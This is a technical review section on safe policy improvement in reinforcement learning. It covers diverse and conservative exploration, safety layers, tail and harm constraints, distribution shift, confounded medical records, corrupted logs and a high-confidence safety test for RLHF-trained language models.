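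### Deploying several safe policies at once

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* points out that policies similar to the one that gathered the data are more likely to pass the next test, so a learner that deploys one policy at a time tends to keep finding similar policies. The paper proposes deploying every policy that passes.

Good policies can choose very different actions. In a four-by-four gridworld, the researchers show two policies of similar quality that take different actions in nine states. Running both gives the learner data on both sets of actions with little or no loss in performance.

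In each round, the learner trains one candidate policy on all the search data and the others on random resamples of it, so that the candidates differ. It tests each candidate on held-out data and splits the next batch of trajectories evenly among those that pass.

Suppose policies P and Q have both passed, and the next two candidates are one that resembles P and one that resembles Q. The table shows the variance of each candidate's estimate, in arbitrary units:

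| Source of the data | Candidate like P | Candidate like Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Q only | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Half from each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average is the same in every row. The researchers prove that, in general, an even split has the same average variance as picking one of the safe policies at random. With an even split, a good candidate is less likely to fail just because it differs from the policy that happened to gather the data.

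The researchers compared this method with a version that trains and deploys one policy at a time, much like Daedalus2. In the gridworld, with 50 runs and 40 trajectories per round, deploying several policies gave a final average return of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for deploying one at a time. With several policies, the learner first confirmed an optimal policy after an average of 16 rounds instead of 22, or 240 fewer trajectories. It did so in all 50 runs, while the one-at-a-time version failed to in five.

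The gains were smaller on two standard control problems. Total return over the whole learning period was 12% higher in the gridworld, 5% higher in mountain car and 3% higher in Acrobot, where a program swings up a two-link pendulum. In both control problems, each new policy was a mixture that gave 90% of its weight to an earlier policy, which left less room for variety. The researchers also expect little benefit where all good policies follow nearly the same path.

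The safety guarantee is weaker than the strict 2015 one. Each test is a t-test, and the learner corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass, not the chance that any bad policy passes. If 20 policies pass at a 5% limit, one of them could be bad on average. The observed error rates were well below 5%.

### Letting earlier gains pay for later trials

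Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, apply the floor to the running total instead of to each policy. If π_i is the policy that the learner runs in trajectory i, then after every k trajectories the learner must satisfy

ρ(π₁) + … + ρ(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × ρ(π_b),

where α is now the share of the baseline's return that the user is willing to risk. The learner doesn't know the expected returns on the left, so it uses lower confidence bounds for them.

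Suppose the baseline's expected return is 0.50 and α is 0.1, so the required total rises by 0.45 with each trajectory. To keep the example simple, each policy's lower bound stays fixed.

| Trajectory | Policy | Lower bound on its return | Running total | Required total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Baseline | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | First trial | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
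| 4 | Improved policy | 0.70 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Second trial | 0.20 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The learner has enough surplus for the second trial only because it ran the improved policy in trajectory 4. If it had run the baseline there, the surplus would have been 0.05, and the second trial would have left the total 0.20 short.

Under this rule, the learner can even try a policy it knows nothing about. If returns can't be negative, such a policy has a lower bound of 0, so one trial uses up 0.45 of surplus, exactly the amount that nine runs of the baseline build up. This policy could never pass the 2015 test, which requires each policy to reach the floor on its own.

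The learner first finds the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours policies that might be very good, including those with little data. It then uses the lower bounds to check whether trying that policy is safe enough, and runs the baseline if it isn't. The estimates use importance sampling, where the denominator of each weight is the average probability under all the policies run so far. If a candidate has produced a tenth of the log, its weights can't exceed 10.

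Daoudi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the condition holds after every trajectory in the run, so the error probability doesn't add up over rounds as it does in Daedalus. They also prove that the extra return lost through caution grows only logarithmically with the number of trajectories. The proof assumes, among other things, that every policy the learner might choose overlaps enough with those it has already run.

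The guarantee is also weaker in that a single trajectory can go much worse than under the baseline. A website may reasonably offset a bad week with a good one, but a hospital doing the same would be offsetting one patient's loss with another's gain.

In a small gridworld with α = 0.1, the method never broke the condition, although an earlier method that builds a model of the environment learned faster. In mountain car, the researchers capped the theoretical margins because they were too wide, so the proof no longer applies. They also set α to 0.5, a very loose condition that allows the learner to lose half the baseline's return. The method still met this condition throughout and performed almost as well as an unrestricted learner.

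### Actions that the baseline has never taken

A music service adds new songs that its current program has never recommended. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) first applies the 2015 bound to this problem. Its learner, Safe OPG, maximises estimated reward while trying to keep the lower bound above 95% of the baseline's average reward. In a simulated film recommender with 800 known films and 200 new ones, Safe OPG almost always met this threshold but hardly ever recommended a new film.

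The bound gives no credit for actions missing from the log, so the known films have to earn the whole guaranteed amount. If known films earn at least v per recommendation and the threshold is C, the largest share of recommendations that can go to new films is

1 − C/v.

If the baseline's average is set to 1 and C = 0.95, a learner that can't improve on the baseline's choice of known films can use 5% of its recommendations for new ones. If it can show that a better choice of known films averages 1.10, it can use about 14%. If the threshold is the baseline's full average and the learner has found no improvement, it can't recommend any new films.

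Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, prove a stricter version for a learner with no data. To guarantee a fraction 1 − ε of the baseline's value whatever the rewards are, the learner must take every action with at least 1 − ε times the baseline's probability. The guarantee would fail if the learner took some action less often than that and only that action earned any reward.

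Kiyohara and colleagues found predictions based on a new item's features unreliable, though in principle such predictions could justify a larger share. Their second experiment used 10,000 document labels as the actions, 2,000 of them new. It compared a prediction-based learner with a rule that follows the baseline 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random. It also tested their own method, DEPSUE, which uses Safe OPG over several deployments and carries surpluses forward. For example, if the first deployment earns 1.10 against a threshold of 0.95, the surplus of 0.15 lowers the second deployment's threshold to 0.80.

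| Method | New labels, poor baseline | New labels, medium baseline | New labels, near-optimal baseline | Runs below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based | 16.7% | 12.3% | 13.1% | 90 of 90 |
| Fixed 5% rule | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 90 |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0 of 90 |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 2 of 90 |

DEPSUE tried more new labels when the baseline was poor, because it could easily improve on the baseline's use of the known ones. With a near-optimal baseline, the fixed rule tried about twice as many new labels as DEPSUE over five deployments and never fell below the threshold. Both of DEPSUE's failures occurred with the near-optimal baseline. The fixed rule needs no estimate, because following the baseline 95% of the time guarantees 95% of the baseline's average even if every new label is worthless. DEPSUE's bound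 is less reliable, partly because Safe OPG repeatedly uses the test data during training. A company with a well-tuned recommender might therefore do better with the fixed rule.

A learner can also use its free share more efficiently. Wan and colleagues give an example in which the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the candidate takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both policies take the third action equally often, so extra data about it doesn't help to compare them. If the user accepts a loss of up to 20%, the usual approach would run the candidate for a fifth of the decisions, which raises the second action's probability to 0.16. The learner could instead keep 80% of each of the baseline's probabilities and give the remaining 20% to the second action, raising its probability to 0.28. Both plans guarantee 80% of the baseline's value, but by the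 measure of noise that Wan and colleagues minimise, the second needs 27% less data for the same accuracy.

### Checking each action against a physical limit

In some physical systems, a sensor can show how close the system is to danger. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use such readings to correct individual actions. Their examples include temperatures in a data centre and a vehicle's distance from obstacles. A neural network learns how strongly an action affects the reading in each state, and the method predicts

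next reading = current reading + g × action,

where g is the network's output. If the prediction exceeds the limit, a "safety layer" makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to the limit. For example, suppose a room is at 24°C, the limit is 25°C and each unit of some action adds 0.5°C. If the policy proposes four units, the prediction is 26°C, so the layer reduces the action to two.

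Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They first trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The learner with the safety layer then never broke a limit in ten training runs of each task. Penalising the learner for getting too close to the walls didn't prevent violations, however wide the penalty zone was. The safety layer's result excludes the initial random episodes, which ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. A real system would need a cautious limit and a backup controller during those episodes.

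The safety layer doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities. Dalal and colleagues consider this a major advantage because people or complicated software control many real systems. The layer does need a measurable sign of danger and enough time to correct course in one or a few steps. Neither condition would hold for a drug that damages the liver over several months if nobody measured liver function. The layer also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance, so a policy could respect every limit and achieve nothing.

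Amodei and colleagues describe a simpler version of the same idea, in which a robot helicopter switches to a hard-coded manoeuvre when it gets too close to the ground. They say this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They doubt that designers could list every failure for a program that runs a power grid. A safety layer has the same weakness, because somebody has to choose the readings and the limits.

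A user can combine a safety layer with the 2015 test. If the same fixed layer corrects both the baseline's and the candidate's actions, it acts as part of the environment. The importance weights still work if the log records the action each policy proposed and its probability. The test protects the average return, and the layer guards against dangers that the sensors can detect.

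## When can a policy pass the test and still do harm?

A policy can pass the test and still do harm if the harm is too rare to pull down its average return. The guarantee still holds in this case, because it covers only the average. The guarantee itself can fail if the environment changes, the analyst has the baseline's action probabilities wrong, or the log contains corrupted records.

### One death in 10,000

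Suppose a hospital's baseline policy gives every patient a return of 0.80. Under a candidate policy, 9,999 in every 10,000 patients get 0.82, and the other one dies and gets 0. The candidate's expected return is 0.9999 × 0.82 = 0.8199, which is higher than the baseline's, so passing it is not an error. But if the hospital treats 50,000 patients a year, about five of them will die each year because of the switch.

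The hospital could try to fix this by penalizing deaths heavily in the reward. If ordinary returns lie between 0 and 1, a death would have to count as about −200 for the two policies to score equally. But the test requires returns between 0 and 1, and rescaling would compress all ordinary returns into the top 0.5% of that range, shrinking a gain of 0.02 to 0.0001. Getting the range term of the strict bound below 0.0001 takes about 86,000 trajectories, so even an improvement that caused no deaths would be very hard to certify.

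The baseline policy's log may contain no sign of a rare danger. If the candidate policy causes one death per 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing at least one such death among 1,000 patients treated under it is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 patients. If the deaths follow an action that the baseline takes a tenth as often as the candidate does, it takes about 300,000 patients from the baseline's log.

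### Bounds on variance and on the worst outcomes

One remedy is to bound something other than the average. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, did this for the variance of a candidate's returns. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, then extended the idea to the whole distribution. They estimate the candidate's probability of a return no higher than v as

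F(v) = (w₁ × [R₁ ≤ v] + … + w_n × [R_n ≤ v]) / n,

where [R ≤ v] is 1 if the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary importance sampling with a different score for each trajectory. In the earlier two-step example, a quarter of the baseline's trajectories are A, A, with a return of 0 and a weight of 0.04. The estimate of F(0) therefore averages 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which is the candidate's true probability of picking A twice.

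To get a guarantee, Chandak and colleagues use the 2015 method to compute confidence intervals for F at several values of v, dividing δ among the intervals. Because F never decreases as v increases, the intervals also bound F between those values, and together they form a band. The lower bound on the average of the worst 5% of returns, for example, comes from the curve in the band that puts the most probability on low returns. All such bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ, so a user can check the mean, the median and the tail without dividing δ further.

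In tests on a diabetes simulator, a recommender and a gridworld, the resulting bound on the mean was competitive with the 2015 bound. Bounds on the variance and on the worst outcomes needed more data than the bound on the median. Bootstrap versions were much tighter but only approximate.

A tail bound catches the rare death only if the user looks far enough into the tail:

| Share of patients with the worst outcomes | Baseline's average in that share | Candidate's average in that share |
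|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.818 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.812 |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.738 |
| 0.01% | 0.80 | 0 |

The candidate still looks better at the 5% and 1% levels. The variance wouldn't help much either, since the deaths would raise it by less than 1% if ordinary returns had a standard deviation of 0.1. The worst 0.1% of trajectories does show the problem, but that group is so small that a useful bound on it needs a very large log. Tail bounds seem better suited to harms that happen in a few of every hundred trajectories.

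### Separate limits on harm

A user who can recognise the harm in a record can also limit it directly. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the 2015 definition of safety to what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, and the algorithm must satisfy

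Pr(g(the returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For sequential decisions, g is the candidate's expected harm minus the baseline's. Harm can be scored as 1 if something bad happened in a trajectory and 0 if not. The learner maximises the ordinary return, but it outputs a new policy only if a held-out test shows with high confidence that the policy's expected harm is no higher than the baseline's. The 2015 method is the special case in which the only harm is a lower return.

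Thomas and his co-authors tested this on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal, and harm was measured by low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. Over 200 trials, a standard learner often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian learner never proposed such a policy, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The experiment was a proof of principle, and the researchers say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

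The constraint uses two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In an example from *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a user wants the probability of harm to be at most 5%. That 5% describes the policy's behavior, while δ is the chance that a misleading log causes the test to pass a policy that breaks the limit.

Under a harm constraint, unlike a test of average return, small gains for other patients cannot offset a rare death, but the learner may keep the baseline forever. No finite log can prove that a different policy never kills anyone, so the hospital has to tolerate some small death rate. If it tolerates one death in 1,000, the strict bound would need about 8,600 trajectories, even for a candidate identical to the baseline and with no deaths in the log. The diabetes test probably needed so little data because low blood sugar is common enough to measure.

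A policy can also cause a kind of harm that the user didn't think of in advance, which Thomas and his co-authors say their framework doesn't address. If a hospital constrained only low blood sugar, for example, the test wouldn't protect patients against kidney damage.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, offer a guarantee for cases where nobody can write down a measure of harm for every step. It is a guarantee about the data used to train a policy, and it doesn't cover the policy. The method works as follows:

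1. People compare pairs of short clips and say which looks safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score states, and the average score ranks whole trajectories.
2. The user draws 200 trajectories at random and labels each as within or over a safety budget.
3. The method takes the top 15% of the log and uses the labels to test whether more than a share α of that selection could be unsafe. If the selection passes, the method tries larger ones until one fails, and certifies the last that passed.
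4. A policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories.

The method has at most a δ chance of certifying a selection whose unsafe share exceeds α. Haroon and Fleming mostly use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, so a certified training set may be a quarter unsafe. The limit is this loose because there are few labels. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%, and the method can certify that selection if at most four of them are unsafe. It couldn't certify the selection at a 5% limit even if all 30 were safe, because a selection that was 5% unsafe would give that result 21% of the time, more than the 10% that δ allows. In the experiments, the method certified nothing at 5%.

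At 25%, it certified selections on four of 15 simulated robot tasks and fell back on a cautious but uncertified selection on the others. Across all 15, the trained policies kept their average cost within budget on 12. The experiments simulated comparisons and labels from the benchmark's own costs, so they don't show how well human judgments would work.

Training on mostly or entirely safe trajectories didn't ensure a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59, over the budget of 20. An older method imitates only trajectories that stayed within budget, yet it produced policies that exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. Small imitation errors can take a policy into states that the safe trajectories never reached.

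The 2015 definition limits errors over all logs rather than among the policies that pass, and the results also include a real case where this is a problem. On a task with a four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws of the labels, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The guarantee still held because wrong certificates were rare overall. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting, with each certificate, how often the method would certify.

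Running the policies directly and bounding their average cost confirmed ten of the 15 as within budget in every repetition. This bound is much closer to what a user wants to know, but getting it requires running an untested policy.

### When the future differs from the past

All these bounds describe the environment that produced the log. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes, and mentioned that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. Daily retraining keeps the data recent, but testing on only recent data leaves fewer trajectories and a wider margin.

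Suppose the baseline earns 0.55 every month. If the hospital or company had run the candidate instead, it would have earned 0.70 in the first month and 0.02 less each month after that, falling to 0.52 in the tenth. The candidate's average over the ten months is 0.61, so it passes the test with enough data. But next month it will probably earn 0.50, which is less than the baseline earns.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, base the test on forecasts. They use per-decision importance sampling to estimate the return the candidate would have had in each past episode, fit a curve to these estimates, and extend it to a future episode. They do the same for the baseline, since its future performance is uncertain too. As in the Safe Exploration Algorithm, the candidate passes if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Each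 bound gets half of the permitted error probability. In the example, the fitted curve would slope downwards and the candidate would fail.

No method can work if the environment may change arbitrarily, so some assumption about the change is unavoidable. A natural one is that the environment's probabilities change only slightly between episodes, but Chandak and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. If the transition probabilities in each state shift by a total of up to ε per episode and rewards lie between −R and R, a policy's expected return can move by as much as

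γRε / (1 − γ)²

per episode. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 3.8 on a scale from −20 to 20, so about ten episodes could take a policy from the best possible return to the worst. They therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known general form, such as a sum of waves.

This assumption rules out sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade of its sensors. The method also requires that the policy's actions don't cause the drift. An advertising policy that gradually annoys visitors or a treatment policy that breeds resistant bacteria would violate this requirement. The intervals come from a form of bootstrap, so they are approximate even when the assumptions hold.

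The 2021 work on whole distributions has a simpler remedy for a single abrupt change, such as a hospital applying a treatment policy to a new population. If the user can assume that no cumulative probability F(v) differs by more than ε between the two populations, the method widens its band by ε on each side. For returns between 0 and 1, this lowers the bound on the mean by at most ε. A policy expected to bring a much larger improvement could still pass the test. In the first advertising example, however, the candidate's advantage was only 0.0005, so allowing for a shift of even 0.001 would cancel that advantage.

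In the same researchers' recommender simulation, users' interests changed over 1,000 episodes. Bounds that ignored this drift failed to contain the true future distribution, and they became badly wrong when interests changed quickly. Bounds based on forecasts were more accurate and appropriately wider.

### Wrong probabilities and hidden causes

Errors in the baseline's probabilities multiply over a trajectory, as the weights do. If every recorded probability in a 20-step trajectory is 10% too low, the trajectory's weight is about eight times too large.

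The best-known medical case is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, by Komorowski and colleagues (2018). They used intensive-care records to learn a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors every four hours. They used weighted importance sampling to estimate how patients would have fared under this policy, and estimated the doctors' action probabilities from how doctors treated patients with similar records.

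In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) raised two objections to studies of this kind. The data may omit something that influenced the doctors, and the effective sample size may be far smaller than the number of patients. The sample can shrink quickly. For example, three days of treatment with a decision every four hours involve 18 decisions. If a policy always picks one dose and doctors independently pick the same dose 80% of the time, they match the policy on all 18 decisions for about 1.8% of patients.

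Data from more patients would solve the second problem but not the first. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors can see this but don't record it. They give a drug to 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others.

| Patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60% | 40% |
| Others | 95% | 90% |

The drug helps everyone, and about 74% of patients survive under the doctors' policy. A candidate policy that never gives the drug would reduce survival to 65%. Half of all patients in the records went without the drug, so an analyst who can't see severity gives each of them a weight of 2. This produces an estimate of 85% for the candidate, because most of the untreated patients were never very ill. The candidate looks 11 percentage points better than the doctors' policy when it is actually 9 points worse, and a larger log would make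 the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

The hidden severity does not bias the estimate if the log contains the true probabilities. Suppose a program had made these choices and recorded its probability of withholding the drug as 0.1 for a severely ill patient and 0.9 for anyone else. The weights would be 10 and 1.11, and the estimate would average 65% even if the log left out severity. Chandak and colleagues prove this in general for their 2021 method. Their example is a loan program that used race and gender in the past, which the law now forbids the new policy from using. This result is a strong reason to randomise and record decisions wherever a program makes them.

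For doctors' records, an analyst can at least consider how wrong the probabilities might be. In the example, 42.5% of all patients went without the drug and survived. If no patient's true chance of going without it exceeded 0.9, every correct weight is at least 1/0.9, and the candidate's survival rate is at least 0.425 / 0.9 = 47%. This lower bound is valid, up to sampling error, and an analyst who used it would reject the candidate. The analyst would also reject many good candidates, and the 0.9 has to come from medical knowledge because it can't be estimated from the log. A randomised trial avoids the problem but requires trying the new policy on patients.

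### Corrupted records

The log also has to be accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas point out that the sepsis work drew on doctors' handwritten notes, which are hard for a program to read reliably. They ask how much a few false trajectories could raise a bad candidate's lower bound in the worst case.

Ozisik and Thomas ran experiments in a gridworld and a diabetes simulator, using logs of 1,500 trajectories and a candidate policy worse than the baseline. When the test used weighted importance sampling, one false trajectory was enough to make the candidate pass. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49, or about 3% of the log. They warn against concluding that ordinary importance sampling is more robust. Weighted importance sampling was more accurate, so its bound was already close to the passing threshold and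 only a small change was needed.

These are worst cases, and accidental errors would usually do less damage. But the researchers note that 49 trajectories could be one morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump. They used the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality rather than the strict 2015 bound. That bound's threshold c should help, because it lets each false trajectory raise the average by at most about c/n.

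Panacea, a defence against false trajectories in the log, caps the importance weights. The user specifies the largest number of false trajectories the log might contain and how much they may inflate the bound, and Panacea calculates the cap. For 1,500 honest trajectories, up to 15 false ones and a tolerance of 0.1, the cap for ordinary importance sampling is about 10. To keep the original guarantee, a candidate policy must then clear the floor by an extra 0.1. In the diabetes simulator, Panacea with a strict tolerance raised the number of false trajectories needed to defeat the weighted test from one to 65.

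The protection depends on the limit the user sets on the number of false records, and the user can't determine that number from the log. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing the limit on known error rates for the software that processed the data. Capping the weights also lowers the estimates of good policies that depend on large weights, so the learner will keep the baseline more often.

### A held-out test for language models

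Researchers have also applied the held-out test to language models, where the main difficulty is measuring harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train two such models, one to measure helpfulness and another, the cost model, to measure harmfulness.

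HC-RLHF splits a set of prompts in two. It uses the first part to train a language model for helpfulness, subject to a deliberately pessimistic limit on average cost. It then scores the model's responses to the second part and returns the model only if a t-test puts the upper bound on its average cost within the limit. It needs no importance weights, because a developer can collect a new model's responses to stored prompts without showing them to any user.

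With probability at least 1 − δ, the method doesn't return a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the average cost in the test follows a bell curve, although Chittepu and colleagues show how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption can fail if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

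Sampling error is a small part of the remaining risk. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin in the t-test is only about 2% of the standard deviation of the costs. The larger risks come from changes in the prompts and from using an average and a learned score to define the guarantee. As with the hospital, an average can hide rare harm. If 99% of responses have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 20, the average is −4.75, well below a limit of 0.

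The cost model can also be wrong, and the t-test does not check its scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the cost model from Safe RLHF, the earlier method on which HC-RLHF builds, marked 94 responses as safe, and that an expert judged eight of them unsafe. The paper promotes a rival cost model, and HC-RLHF uses a third, so the error rate may not apply to HC-RLHF. But testing on more prompts would not remove a systematic error of this kind.

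The limit of 0 also lacks a clear meaning, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. The training objective depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so nothing in the objective makes 0 the boundary between harmful and harmless. Safe RLHF had extra training terms that pushed harmful responses' scores up and harmless ones' down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. To give the limit a clear meaning, a developer would need people to label a sample of responses as acceptable or not.

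In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF returned no model that was unsafe as measured by the cost model. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9.5%, which only just supports the guaranteed limit of 10%. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. GPT-4, a judge more independent of the cost model, rated HC-RLHF's responses to 100 new prompts less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This suggests that the training helped, but it doesn't validate the certificate.

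*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a later method by Chittepu and colleagues (2026), as constraining the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. A developer using RAD could no longer offset a few very harmful responses with many harmless ones, but the costs would still come from a learned model.
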